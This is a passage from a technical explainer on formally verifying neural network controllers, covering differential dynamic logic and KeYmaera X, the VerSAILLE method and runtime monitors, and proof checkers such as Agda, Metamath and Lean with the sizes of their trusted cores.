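A run may stop at any moment, so "after every run" covers every moment of the journey, however long it is. This example is simplified; the original, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), also permits other accelerations.

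The program ctrl is a control envelope, which lists the allowed actions and leaves the choice among them open. Braking is always allowed. Coasting is allowed only if the car could coast for the full $T$ seconds and still brake in time. If $B = 5$ m/s², $T = 1$ s and the closing speed is 15 m/s, braking takes 22.5 m. With a gap of 40 m, a second of coasting leaves 25 m, so the car may coast. With a gap of 30 m, it leaves only 15 m, so the car must brake. The earlier condition on the network, $f(p,v) \le -B$, would have forced full braking in both cases.

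### From all future time to algebra

To prove a claim about a loop, one chooses an invariant $J$ and proves that $J is true at the start, that one pass through the loop preserves it, and that it implies the safety property. Here $J$ can be $2Bp > v^2$, which is the earlier condition $h > 0$ multiplied by $2B$. It is true at the start by assumption, and it implies $p > 0$ as before. The proof that the loop preserves $J$ splits the choice in ctrl into two cases, using the dL axiom that a property holds after every run of $\alpha\cup\beta$ exactly when it holds after every run of $\alpha$ and after every run of $\beta$.

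In each case, $J$ has to stay true while the cars move. One could solve the differential equation and check the solution at every time, but many equations have no solution that one can write down. The differential invariant rule avoids this. To prove that $e > 0$ stays true, it is enough that $e > 0$ at the start and that the derivative of $e$ is never negative. The prover computes this derivative symbolically and replaces $p'$ and $v'$ with the right-hand sides of the differential equation. When the car brakes, $v' = B$, so

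$$(2Bp - v^2)' = 2Bp' - 2vv' = 2Bv - 2vB = 0.$$

The quantity $10p - v^2$ never changes. With a gap of 40 m and a closing speed of 15 m/s, it is $10 \times 40 - 15^2 = 175$. When the gap stops shrinking, $v$ is zero, so $10p = 175$ and the cars are 17.5 m apart. We can find this distance without calculating that the gap takes three seconds to stop shrinking.

Coasting is harder. Now $v' = 0$, and the derivative of $2Bp - v^2$ is $2Bv$, which is negative while the gap is closing, so the rule does not apply. The claim is still true, because the test in ctrl left enough room and the clock limits how long the car coasts. The proof needs a quantity that includes the clock:

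$$e = 2B\big(p + (T - c)v\big) - v^2, \qquad e' = 2B(v - v) = 0.$$

At $c = 0$ the test guarantees $e > 0$, so $e$ stays positive. While the gap is closing, $(T-c)v$ is zero or negative, so $2Bp - v^2$ is at least $e$. If the gap is not closing, then $2Bv \ge 0$ and the original quantity works. Adding $e > 0$ to the known facts before proving $J$ is a differential cut, another rule of the logic.

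Platzer reports that if a proposed invariant of a differential equation can be expressed in real arithmetic, dL can prove it when it is true and disprove it when it is false, but someone still has to come up with $e$.

Teuber and colleagues print their invariant with $\ge$ where the formula above has $>$, and that version fails at the boundary. A car closing at 15 m/s from exactly 22.5 m comes to rest relative to the other car when the gap is zero, which violates $p > 0$. Their appendix also gives the acceleration the opposite sign from the model in their main text. A sound prover would not accept the claim as printed, so the file they checked presumably differs from the paper. Anyone who relies on the proof should read that file.

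### KeYmaera X: one main rule and an outside solver

KeYmaera X, the main theorem prover for dL, is designed to apply general axioms to particular programs safely, a problem every prover faces. One axiom of dL states that if $p$ is true, it is still true after running $\alpha$. This is correct only if $\alpha$ changes none of the variables in $p$. Otherwise one could "prove" that $x > 0$ still holds after the assignment $x := x - 1$, which is false when $x$ starts at $0.5$. Provers traditionally enforce such conditions with special code for each axiom, and an error in any of that code can make the prover unsound.

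*A Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2015) replaces these patterns with a finite list of axioms, each a concrete formula. A single rule, uniform substitution, replaces the symbols in an axiom with actual programs and formulas and checks that no variable changes its meaning in the process, so the code for this check exists only once. The kernel of KeYmaera X then needs little more than a copy of each axiom, the substitution rule, variable renaming and some propositional rules for speed. According to *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2016), this kernel is 2.5% of the size of the corresponding core in the older prover KeYmaera.

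Tactics outside the kernel do everything else, such as splitting cases, proposing invariants and choosing which rule to try next. As in the LCF architecture, only the kernel can create a theorem, so a tactic that guesses a wrong invariant ends with a goal it cannot prove. A proof can therefore be sent as a model and a tactic script, which the recipient reruns. For example, a log printed in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) shows a script that supplies a six-part loop invariant, lets an automatic tactic prove that the invariant holds at the start, and passes arithmetic to the SMT solver Z3.

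A dL proof gradually removes programs and differential equations until only real arithmetic is left, such as "if $B > 0$ and $2Bp > v^2$, then $p > 0$". Algorithms can decide all such formulas, although the time can grow doubly exponentially in the worst case. KeYmaera X sends the formulas to Mathematica or Z3 and normally accepts the answer. An error in the solver could therefore make KeYmaera X accept a false claim, so the trusted core includes the solver, which is a very large program, as well as the small kernel.

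For formulas whose only quantifiers are "for all", the solver can instead supply polynomial witnesses, similar to the sum-of-squares identity for the one-neuron controller. Platzer writes that this works in practice for problems of medium complexity. Other procedures produce full proofs for real arithmetic, but they handle only a few variables, and only the older KeYmaera used them. Researchers have proved the rules of dL sound in Isabelle and Coq (now Rocq), but those proofs don't cover Mathematica or Z3.

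### VerSAILLE: what the network has to satisfy

One could in principle write a learned controller into the hybrid program, but it would be far too large for this kind of proof. Platzer estimates that writing out the decision table of ACAS X, a newer collision avoidance system for aircraft, would have taken about half a trillion cases. VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, keeps the network out of the dL proof and works in three steps:

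1. Somebody proves in KeYmaera X that a control envelope is safe, as above.
2. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula about the current state and the chosen action. The formula is true only for actions that the envelope allows.
3. A network verifier looks for a state that satisfies the loop invariant but where the network's action makes the formula false.

If the verifier returns UNSAT, the network never leaves the envelope, and the safety proof applies to it for unlimited time. To prove this, Teuber and colleagues define a hybrid program, called the nondeterministic mirror, that behaves exactly like the network, and show that the envelope allows everything the mirror does. The restriction to the invariant matters because the network may do anything in states that the system never reaches.

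With $B = 5$ and $T = 1$, a network that chooses between braking and coasting fails if it coasts at some state where

$$10p > v^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10(p + v) \le v^2.$$

The state $p = 30$, $v = -15$ satisfies both, so a network that coasts there is not safe. These conditions are quadratic, and ordinary network verifiers accept only linear ones, so Teuber and colleagues developed a procedure called Mosaic. It encloses each curve between straight lines and splits the question into linear queries for an existing verifier, nnenum. Because the lines are approximate, some of the counterexamples may be false, so Z3 checks the exact polynomial conditions in the region each counterexample belongs to. The network is linear in that region, so Z3 has to handle only its few inputs, not its hundreds of neurons.

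The theorem assumes that the network verifier is sound. The paper does not describe a certificate for the verifier's UNSAT answers, so the trusted base includes nnenum, Z3 and the program that draws the lines. Proof-producing network verifiers could replace part of this trusted base for the linear queries.

### What the verifier found

Teuber and colleagues tried the method on three systems. The first was a car like the one above, with networks of 128 and 256 ReLU neurons. Each analysis took 47 to 300 seconds. The larger network output unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. The researchers retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. The verifier then proved it safe except at gaps of less than 0.08, where a backup controller has to brake.

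Six general solvers, including Z3, cvc5 and Mathematica, failed to answer the same problem within 12 hours. Four other tools, which simulate the network and the car together for sets of starting states, were tested on 0.009% of the state space. Only one of them proved anything. It took 711 seconds to prove that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds.

The second system was a set of networks for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft, each with 270 ReLU neurons. There is one network for each previous advisory, and the analysis covered eight of them in encounters with an aircraft in level flight. The networks that follow "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. For each, the verifier listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with counterexamples, and the analysis took between 3.6 and 5.5 hours. In one case, the pilot has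 been told to climb and the network reverses the advice, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. The two safety results do not extend to encounters with a climbing or descending aircraft, because a partial search found counterexamples. The analysis also ignored the advisory "clear of conflict".

The third system was an airship that had to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. After 1.4 million training steps, its controller flew 30,000 steps without a crash, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the state space and confirmed real counterexamples in 72 regions. The test missed them because the dangerous sequences of gusts are extremely rare when the wind is uniformly random. This controller might be acceptable to an operator who cares about the probability of a crash, but the dL claim is false if any crash is possible, however rare.

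### A simulator that broke its own specification

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the method to a highway car from a public case study. Their envelope is more realistic than the one above because the other car may brake or accelerate at any time, the reaction time can vary up to a limit, and the brakes may not always deliver full force. The network's input includes up to four other cars, but the envelope covers only one. For the rest, they assume each is slower than the car in front of it.

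Before verifying anything, they found that the simulator did not match its written specification. In the specification, the action "brake" always slows the car, but in the simulator it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 therefore sped up to 15 when the network "braked". The dL proof did not apply to networks trained in this way, so they trained a new one whose actions set the acceleration directly.

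The new network was also unsafe. In the simulator's default environment, the analysis found 538 crashes, and an improved version of the network crashed too. The study did not produce a safe highway controller, but it did produce a useful, precise list of failures and evidence that the training environment partly caused them.

### Certificates for computed trajectories

*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) brings certificates in the strict sense to differential equations. Many tools compute where a system can go within a fixed time by using Taylor models, each of which combines a polynomial that approximates the solution with an interval that bounds the error. These tools are complex and use floating-point numbers.

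One of Qian and Platzer's examples is $x' = x^2$, where $x$ starts at any value $z$ between 1 and 1.25 and runs for $\frac18$ of a time unit. The proposed approximation is $z + z^2t$, with an error of at most $\frac18$. The check starts by assuming that the solution stays within this error, which bounds $x^2$, the rate at which $x$ changes. Integrating over time then puts the error between $-\frac{3}{64}$ and $\frac{21}{256}$, or about −0.047 and 0.082. This is strictly inside the assumed range, so a fixed-point theorem implies that the true solution stays within the assumed error throughout.

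The new format expresses such arguments as dL proofs. Qian and Platzer prove that such a proof exists for every approximation that passes this test with some margin. KeYmaera X can check the proofs without changes to its kernel, and a dedicated checker written in Lean 4 is faster. While developing the method, Qian and Platzer found soundness bugs in two existing tools. The format covers polynomial equations over a limited time, so it complements proofs by invariant, which have no time limit.

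### Checking the controller while it runs

In an older use of the ModelPlex formula, engineers evaluate it each time the network chooses an action, instead of proving beforehand that the network always satisfies it. If the car is at $p = 30$, $v = -15$ and the network chooses to coast, the formula is false and a fallback controller brakes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes this as finishing the proof at run time, because the offline part shows that every step of the model is safe and the measurements show that the actual step is one of these.

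Monitoring works for a network of any size without anyone inspecting its internals, but it needs a fallback that is safe in every state of the invariant. The network may also perform badly if the monitor overrules it often. Many networks rank their possible actions, so one variant, Justified Speculative Control, picks the highest-ranked action that passes the check. Engineers can also use the monitor during training to give the network early feedback on unsafe choices, although Platzer cautions that the network may come to depend on the monitor's corrections.

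ModelPlex can also monitor the physical model. In the car example, such a monitor would detect that the front car is not keeping a constant speed, but only after the fact, when braking may no longer be enough. A monitor also rejects everything if the model is wrong. In Platzer's example, the model has a ball bounce back to its full height, so the monitor would reject every real ball. Prebet and colleagues had the same problem with the highway simulator. It diverged so far from their model that the full check would have disabled their shield in most states, so they checked only whether the state was inside the invariant.

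A ModelPlex formula is about exact real numbers, which no processor can handle, so VeriPhy converts it to machine arithmetic. It then compiles the formula with CakeML, a compiler that has been proved correct, into machine code that checks every action of the controller and replaces the unsafe ones. A chain of theorem provers covers each step. Trusting the monitor therefore does not require trusting the compiler or assuming that rounding errors are harmless. VerSAILLE gives no such guarantee for the network, and its proof does not cover the network's rounding errors.

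### What dL leaves out

The logic that Platzer describes has no operator for probability. A hybrid program for the one-neuron controller can include both possible outcomes of a step,

$$\big(x := x/2 \;\cup\; x := x/2 + 5\big)^*,$$

but not that the second has probability 0.1. The claim that $x$ stays below 8 is then simply false, because two shocks in a row can break it. The formula with $\langle\ \rangle$ is true but useless, since it only claims that some lucky run reaches the target. The 98.9% success rate has no place in either formula.

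Even for systems without randomness, dL tools are better at proving safety (nothing bad happens) than liveness (the controller finishes its task). *RDFdL* (2026) notes that KeYmaera X supports safety proofs well and liveness proofs poorly, and rewrites its own reachability claim to avoid the problem.

The proofs also take skilled work. Tools can now generate some invariants and envelopes, but Platzer expects users to help by applying their knowledge of the system's design where the computations become too large. VerSAILLE can reuse this work across many networks, because the envelope and its proof stay the same when someone retrains the controller. Verifying the new network is automatic, as long as it is small. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues had verified contained 270 neurons.

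## General proof languages: Agda, Metamath and Lean

The formats described so far are specialized. Alethe proofs refute SMT formulas, Marabou's trees refute queries about ReLU networks, and dL proofs concern hybrid programs. None has rules for proving the theorem that gives a probability of success when the four RASM conditions hold. A general proof language has a logic strong enough for ordinary mathematics, so the theorem can be stated and proved in it.

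In a general proof language, an engineer can also define what a ReLU neuron computes and how the car moves, and then prove that a solver's query follows from these definitions, instead of trusting the program that wrote the query. *TorchLean* (2026), for example, formalizes neural networks in Lean. Since a checker is itself a program, one can also prove that it accepts only true claims, as Desmartin and colleagues did in Imandra for Marabou's proof trees.

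### Agda: proofs as programs

Agda is a functional programming language whose types can depend on values. *Termination Checking in Agda-Core* (Jacques, 2026) gives the example of `Vec A n`, the type of lists with exactly `n` elements of type `A`. A function that returns the first element can require a list of length `suc n` ($n+1$), so the type checker rejects any program that applies it to an empty list. Such a type can state that a controller's network takes two numbers and returns one.

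As in LFSC, statements are types and proofs are the values of those types. In Agda the proofs are also programs, and a proof by induction is a recursive function. Agda therefore has to reject functions that never return. Jacques shows why with a two-line example:

```
wrong : zero ≡ suc zero
wrong = wrong
```

In Agda, one can state that $0 = 1$ and define the proof as itself. The types match, so only the termination check stops Agda from accepting it. Anything can be proved from $0 = 1$, including that any given controller is safe.

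No program can decide for every function whether it terminates, so proof assistants use stricter tests that also reject some good functions. Rocq's test, the guard condition, requires one argument to get smaller in every recursive call. Consider a function with $f(0,0) = 0$ and the rules

$$f(m, n+1) = f(m, n), \qquad f(m+1, 0) = f(m, 0).$$

Starting from $(3,2)$, $f$ goes through $(3,1)$, $(3,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(1,0)$ to $(0,0)$ and stops. The guard condition rejects $f$ because neither argument shrinks in both rules. Agda uses the more permissive size-change principle, which accepts $f$. Agda records which arguments shrink and which stay the same in each call, combines these records along chains of calls, and accepts a function if every loop that could repeat forever makes some argument smaller. Like a ranking supermartingale, but without the randomness, this test relies on a quantity that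 cannot keep falling forever.

According to *Mechanising Denotational Semantics in Agda* (2026), Agda's type checker also checks recursive data types for positivity and universe levels for consistency. Universe levels form the hierarchy that stops a type from containing itself.

### Separating a core from Agda

Cockx (2019), an Agda developer, conceded on the project's mailing list (*Small Kernel*) that Agda had a "much shakier foundation" than Coq or Lean. Agda has an internal language with an independent checker, but that checker accepts definitions of types and functions without checking them. The trusted core therefore also includes the termination check and the coverage check, which confirms that a function defined by cases covers every case. If the coverage check failed to detect a missing case, Agda could accept a safety proof for a car's controller that omits the case in which the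 car crashes.

The core also includes the conversion checker, which decides whether two expressions become equal once Agda has computed them. This checker shares most of its code with the constraint solver, which makes expressions match (unification) to work out the parts of a program that the user left blank, whereas in Coq the two are separate algorithms. When another user asked how large Agda's kernel was, Cockx replied that it was very hard to measure because the code is mixed up with the code that translates the user's input. He also saw an advantage in this, since Agda's developers had added many experimental features, which would have been much harder with a fixed core language.

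Agda Core is an attempt to give Agda the kernel it lacks. In *Building a Correct-by-Construction Type Checker for a Dependently Typed Core Language*, Liesnikov and Cockx wrote typing rules for a subset of Agda's internal language and built a type checker for them in Agda. For each program it accepts, the checker must return evidence that the program obeys these rules, whereas an ordinary checker only answers yes or no. A coding mistake therefore cannot make the checker accept a program that breaks the rules.

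Jacques extended this method to termination. For a simplified guard condition, he produced a working checker that returns evidence. Agda's own test, the size-change principle, is much harder to handle this way. He wrote down its rules but no complete checker, because a checker would have to search the graph of calls and reason about infinitely many loops. Agda Core therefore can't yet certify every recursive function that Agda accepts. Its correctness proof also relies on present-day Agda to check it.

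### Metamath: substitution and little else

Norman Megill developed Metamath in 1990. Its checker has no built-in rules for numbers, quantifiers or even "and". A Metamath file lists axioms and theorems that contain variables, and each proof step replaces the variables in an earlier statement with expressions. The checker carries out the replacement and compares the result with what the proof requires.

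The only complication is that some replacements are invalid. For example, the rule "if $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ for every $x$" is correct as long as $\varphi$ doesn't contain $x$. Replacing $\varphi$ with $x > 2$ would give "if $x > 2$, then every $x$ is greater than 2", which is false. The rule therefore has a condition, enforced by the checker, that $\varphi$ can't be replaced with an expression containing $x$. *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) describes substitution with this check as essentially the whole algorithm and counts 17 verifiers, written in almost as many programming languages.

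So little is built into the checker that a library has to supply everything else. The main library, set.mm, builds mathematics from the axioms of set theory and contained more than 23,000 proofs when Carneiro described it.

Metamath also shifts some of the risk of error from the checker to the proof file, because a definition is just another axiom and the standard does not require a verifier to examine it. An engineer who "defines" a constant by $c = c + 1$ can prove that $0 = 1$. The definitions in set.mm follow a convention that prevents this, but only one of the 17 verifiers checks that definitions follow it.

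Metamath also stores formulas as strings of symbols, which can be ambiguous. Without brackets, "false → false → false" could mean "false → (false → false)", which is true, or "(false → false) → false", which is false. A proof of the first would then also pass as a proof of the second. The brackets in set.mm prevent this, but the checker does not require them.

### Metamath Zero: one file to read and one to check

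Carneiro's own system, Metamath Zero, stores formulas as trees and has built-in definitions, which removes both problems but makes the verifier slightly larger. It also splits a proof into two files. A readable `.mm0` file states the axioms, the definitions and the theorems to prove, and a binary `.mmb` file contains the proofs. The verifier checks whether the proofs in the second file prove the statements in the first.

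Carneiro illustrates the purpose with a competition to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The organiser publishes the theorem as an `.mm0` file and invites anyone to submit proofs. Some entrants may be dishonest or send gigabytes of machine-generated proof, but the organiser has to read and trust only the `.mm0` file and the verifier. A regulator could likewise publish a safety claim and let suppliers submit proofs.

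The program that produces a proof can be as complex as its author likes. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) mentions tactics and external solvers, which are acceptable as long as the result is a self-contained file that the verifier can check. Carneiro supplies a separate proof assistant, MM1, for writing proofs, and it doesn't need to be trusted. He also runs the verifier as a separate process, because many provers keep their kernel inside a larger program, and if that program is written in a language like C++, a memory error anywhere in it can corrupt the kernel. He eventually aims to prove the verifier correct down to its machine code.

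### Lean: tactics above a kernel

Lean combines a separate kernel with a great deal of automation. Its logic, like Agda's, uses dependent types. As Doll and Shames (2026) describe in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, the user states a theorem and calls tactics, each of which either proves the current goal or replaces it with simpler ones. For example, `ring` proves equations by algebra and `linarith` proves linear inequalities. When no goals remain, the tactics have produced a proof term, and the kernel checks that the term's type matches the theorem. Users can write new tactics in Lean itself.

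Lean users can leave a gap in a proof with the command `sorry`, which corresponds to a hole in Alethe. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which makes these gaps easy to find. Most mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms. One makes logically equivalent statements equal, another lets a proof choose an element of any nonempty type, and the last concerns types that treat related elements as the same.

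*Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) reports that its theorems contain no `sorry` and depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the theorems is Stiemke's theorem, a relative of Farkas' lemma, in a module of about two hundred lines. Lean can therefore prove the kind of mathematics that other checkers build into their code.

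Anyone who receives a Lean proof from an untrusted source can recheck it. The formal proofs for *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026) run to about 3,700 lines, which the author produced interactively with the AI model Claude. A referee doesn't have to read them. The Lean comparator, a tool from the organisation that maintains Lean, replays the proofs through the kernel in a sandbox, which limits what the submitted files can do. The replay doesn't protect against an error in the kernel itself. To guard against that, one can export the proof terms to an independent checker, such as nanoda, which is written in Rust.

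### The same inequality in both languages

The Alethe proof for the one-neuron controller needs the fact that the neuron is active, which means deriving $x > 0$ from $x > 2$. In the style of Metamath's set.mm, the proof looks like this, where $\varphi$ stands for whatever assumptions are in force:

| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\varphi \to x \in \mathbb{R}$ | given |
| 2 | $\varphi \to 2 < x$ | given |
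| 3 | $\varphi \to 0 \in \mathbb{R}$ | `0red` |
| 4 | $2 \in \mathbb{R}$ | `2re` |
| 5 | $\varphi \to 2 \in \mathbb{R}$ | `a1i` applied to step 4 |
| 6 | $0 < 2$ | `2pos` |
| 7 | $\varphi \to 0 < 2$ | `a1i` applied to step 6 |
| 8 | $\varphi \to 0 < x$ | `lttrd` applied to steps 3, 5, 1, 7 and 2 |

The theorem `lttrd` states that if $A$, $B$ and $C$ are real numbers with $A < B$ and $B < C$, then $A < C$. In the last step, the checker substitutes 0 for $A$, 2 for $B$ and $x$ for $C$ in the theorem's five hypotheses, and compares the results with the five steps listed. The actual file also contains steps showing that each string of symbols is a well-formed expression, and proofs of `2pos` and the other theorems, down to the axioms.

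In Lean, with its mathematical library mathlib, the proof is one word:

```
example (x : ℝ) (h : 2 < x) : 0 < x := by
  linarith
```

The tactic finds the same Farkas coefficients as step `t5` of the Alethe proof and automatically builds a proof term from them for the kernel. That term is also much longer than the one-word tactic call.

Agda is "heavy" because its trusted core is large, while Metamath is "heavy" because its proofs are long.

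The difference grows with the claim. This Lean file defines the controller, one step of the system and the average over the shock, and proves the expected decrease for $V(x) = x/4$:

```
noncomputable def ctrl (x : ℝ) : ℝ := -(1/2) * max 0 x
noncomputable def next (x w : ℝ) : ℝ := x + ctrl x + w
noncomputable def avg (V : ℝ → ℝ) (x : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  9/10 * V (next x 0) + 1/10 * V (next x 5)

theorem decrease (x : ℝ) (h : 2 < x) :
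    avg (fun y => y / 4) x + 1/8 ≤ x / 4 := by
  have r : max 0 x = x := max_eq_right (by linarith)
  have e : avg (fun y => y / 4) x = x / 8 + 1/8 := by
    simp only [avg, next, ctrl, r]
    ring
  rw [e]
  linarith
```

The line labelled `r` shows that the neuron is active, and `e` computes the average. A complete Metamath proof would need a separate theorem for each rearrangement, together with proofs that every term is a real number and that no divisor is zero.

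In this file, unlike in the SMT query, the average follows from a definition of the system. An engineer could also define the shock as a probability distribution, which in Lean requires a proof that the probabilities add up to 1. That proof would fail if the engineer typed 0.09 instead of 0.9, a mistake that goes unnoticed in SMT-LIB.

### Vehicle and the car in the crosswind

Agda and Lean are poor tools for proving facts about a network with hundreds of neurons, so the specification language Vehicle uses Marabou for those proofs. The user writes down the property that the network should have, and Vehicle sends it to Marabou. Vehicle also exports the property to Agda, where the user proves what follows for the whole system. Cordeiro and colleagues describe Vehicle as also dependently typed, so it can detect a vector of the wrong length before verification starts.

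Vehicle's developers illustrate this with a car that must stay on a straight road in a crosswind. In outline, let $p_t$ be the car's distance from the centre line and $w_t$ the speed of the wind pushing it sideways. A noisy sensor reports $s_t$, which is within 0.25 of $p_t$. The network reads $s_t$ and $s_{t-1}$ and changes the car's sideways velocity $v$ by $u_t$:

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t + w_{t+1}.$$

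The wind changes by at most 1 per step, and the road ends at a distance of 3 on each side. The network has to satisfy

$$-1.25 < u_t + 2s_t - s_{t-1} < 1.25$$

whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25. This condition is linear and concerns a single use of the network, so Marabou can check it.

The proof in Agda covers the rest. Rewriting the equations to eliminate the velocity gives

$$p_{t+1} = u_t + 2p_t - p_{t-1} + (w_{t+1} - w_t).$$

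Replacing the true positions with the sensor readings introduces an error of at most $2 \times 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75$, and the change in the wind adds at most 1. The next position is therefore less than $1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3$ from the centre. If the car is on the road at two consecutive steps, it is also on the road at the next, and by induction it never leaves. Marabou cannot express a claim about unlimited time, and the network's property would be hard to prove in Agda, so the example needs both tools.

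But Agda never checks a proof of that property. The network appears in the Agda file as a name without a definition, and Agda accepts the property because Marabou reported it as proved. If Marabou's answer is wrong, the file still passes the type checker, and the car may leave the road. Komendantskaya considers this a weakness of any language that relies on network solvers, and lists giving Vehicle certificate checkers like the one in Imandra as future work. For now, the trusted base includes Marabou as well as Agda's large core and Vehicle's two translations.

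The theorem also doesn't cover gusts that change the wind by more than 1. When Komendantskaya was writing, Vehicle worked only with Agda, and she would like it to support more proof assistants. She suggests KeYmaera X for differential equations and Rocq for probabilities, because Rocq's Mathematical Components library covers much of probability theory.

### Theorems about certificates in Lean

Doll and Shames have started a Lean library for control theory. One of its main results is a theorem about Lyapunov functions. Let $V$ be a continuous function that is zero on a set $K$, positive elsewhere, and never increases along a trajectory. If the set of states with $V \le \delta_0$ is compact for some $\delta_0 > 0$, then trajectories stay as close to $K$ as one likes, provided they start close enough to it.

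Their proof has two parts. First, a trajectory that starts in the region $V \le \varepsilon$ cannot leave it, because $V$ never rises. Second, these regions shrink toward $K$ as $\varepsilon$ decreases. Neither part requires the state to move continuously, so the theorem covers continuous, discrete and hybrid systems, which textbooks often treat separately.

Like Paulson, they warn about wrong definitions, which Lean does not detect. Suppose someone swaps the two limits when defining the unsafe set of the one-neuron system, so that it contains the states with $x \ge 10$ and $x \le 8$. That set is empty, so every controller avoids it, and Lean will accept a proof of this. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) likewise relies on human experts to notice such mistakes.

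*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies Lean to particular systems. A large language model proposes a Lyapunov function or a barrier certificate, along with a controller if the system needs one. The framework lists the inequalities to prove and sends each to an SMT solver or to Lean. For Lean, the language model writes the proof and can revise it after an error, but it may not change the theorem. The framework rejects any proof with a `sorry` or an unusual axiom. Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that the inequalities imply safety or stability.

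In one of their examples, the state has two coordinates and the barrier is $W = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which is positive inside a circle of radius 1. The state cannot leave the circle if $W$ is rising at every point on it. The formula for $W$'s rate of change contains $\cos x_1$, which Z3 doesn't support. Another solver, dReal, requires limits on the variables, and cvc5 ran out of time after 30 seconds. The language model's third attempt in Lean succeeded. It splits the rate into three parts. The first is at least $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which equals 1 on the circle, the second is at least $-\frac{7}{10}$, and the third is never negative because $1 + \cos x_1 \ge 0$. The rate is therefore at least $\frac{3}{10}$. An engineer could have given dReal the limits it requires, since both coordinates lie between −1 and 1 on the circle, so this example doesn't show that no SMT solver can prove the result.

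The method found and verified certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark systems. When Cao and colleagues tried to verify those 81 certificates with SMT solvers alone, 22 remained unresolved, so Lean clearly helps. But many of the proofs still rely partly on SMT solvers. The framework accepts a solver's UNSAT answer as sufficient evidence that an inequality holds, so for those inequalities the trusted base includes the solvers as well as Lean's kernel.

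### Martingales and the missing theorem

Cao and colleagues' theorems cover systems without noise. A RASM needs probability theory, and *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) names supermartingale convergence and maximal inequalities as the two main ingredients of reach-avoid certificates. A convergence theorem gives conditions under which a random process settles to a limit, and a maximal inequality bounds the probability that the process ever exceeds a given level.

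Much of this theory has already been machine-checked. *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib* (Ying and Degenne, 2022) proves the main convergence theorems and Doob's maximal inequality in Lean. The formalization is about 9,200 lines long, and all of it is now in mathlib. The paper mentions an earlier Coq proof of one of the convergence theorems. Ata Keskin added an Isabelle theory of martingales to the Archive of Formal Proofs in 2023.

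A proof about a controller also has to connect single steps with whole runs. The definition of a system only gives the probabilities for the next state, while a reach-avoid claim concerns infinitely long runs. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem constructs the probability distribution over runs from the probabilities of single steps. This theorem is formalized in Mathlib too, and *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) cites the formalization.

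Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked proof of the RASM theorem, although one may exist in a code repository. The mathematics is unlikely to be the obstacle. The usual form of Doob's inequality concerns processes that tend to rise, so it doesn't apply directly to a RASM, but the argument that freezes the process $M_t$ doesn't use that inequality and needs little beyond averages and a limit. A Lean user working through that argument's bound on the expected number of steps would have found that the version in Žikelić and colleagues' appendix is missing a division by $\varepsilon$, because Lean would not have accepted the bound as printed.

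With the RASM theorem in the library, the user could complete the one-neuron example by combining that theorem with `decrease` and the three simpler conditions. This would formally prove that the system reaches $[0,2]$ without entering $[8,10]$ with probability at least one half. The final statement would not mention $V$ or supermartingales, so a regulator would only have to read the definitions of the system and the two sets.

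## What a small trusted core buys and what it costs

A Lean proof about the one-neuron controller is checked by Lean's kernel, an Alethe proof by a checker such as Carcara, and an LFSC proof by the LFSC checker using its signature. An error in any of these can cause a false claim to be certified. The standard defence is to keep the trusted core small, so that people can find its errors or prove that it has none. Reported sizes range from about 500 to about 20,000 lines.

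### How large the cores are

Even experienced users often don't know how large their own system's trusted core is. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) told other Lean users that he had praised Lean's small core for years without knowing how many lines it had. Floris van Doorn replied with a tentative estimate of 20,000 lines for the kernel and put the external checkers Lean4Lean and nanoda at 6,000 to 8,000. A forum thread about Rocq, *Coq trusted kernel code size*, cites a presentation that gives 18,000 lines. The smallest figure is about 500 lines, for the kernel of HOL Light, a relative of Isabelle/HOL. Mark Adams, the developer of HOL Zero, mentioned it on the Isabelle mailing list in January 2012, after Schmalz asked which prover gives the strongest guarantees.

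| Core | Reported size | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | about 500 lines | inference kernel | Schmalz thread, 2012 |
| LFSC | 5,500 + 2,000 lines | checker and signatures | Topos Institute slides, 2023 |
| Lean4Lean, nanoda | 6,000–8,000 lines | external checkers, with code for printing | Dvořák thread, 2025 |
| Carcara | 12,000 lines | checker and untrusted elaborator | Topos Institute slides, 2023 |
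| Rocq | 18,000 lines | kernel | *Coq trusted kernel code size*, undated |
| Lean | about 20,000 lines | kernel, a rough estimate | Dvořák thread, 2025 |
| KeYmaera X | 2.5% of the older KeYmaera's core | kernel without the arithmetic solver | paper on its calculus, 2016 |
| Agda | "very hard to measure" | no clear boundary | Cockx, 2019 |

A Metamath verifier probably belongs near the top of this table, with the Metamath Zero verifier close behind. *Lean-SMT* (2025) points out that Ethos users also trust the Eunoia signature, so the count for Ethos would have to include the signature as well as the checker's own code.

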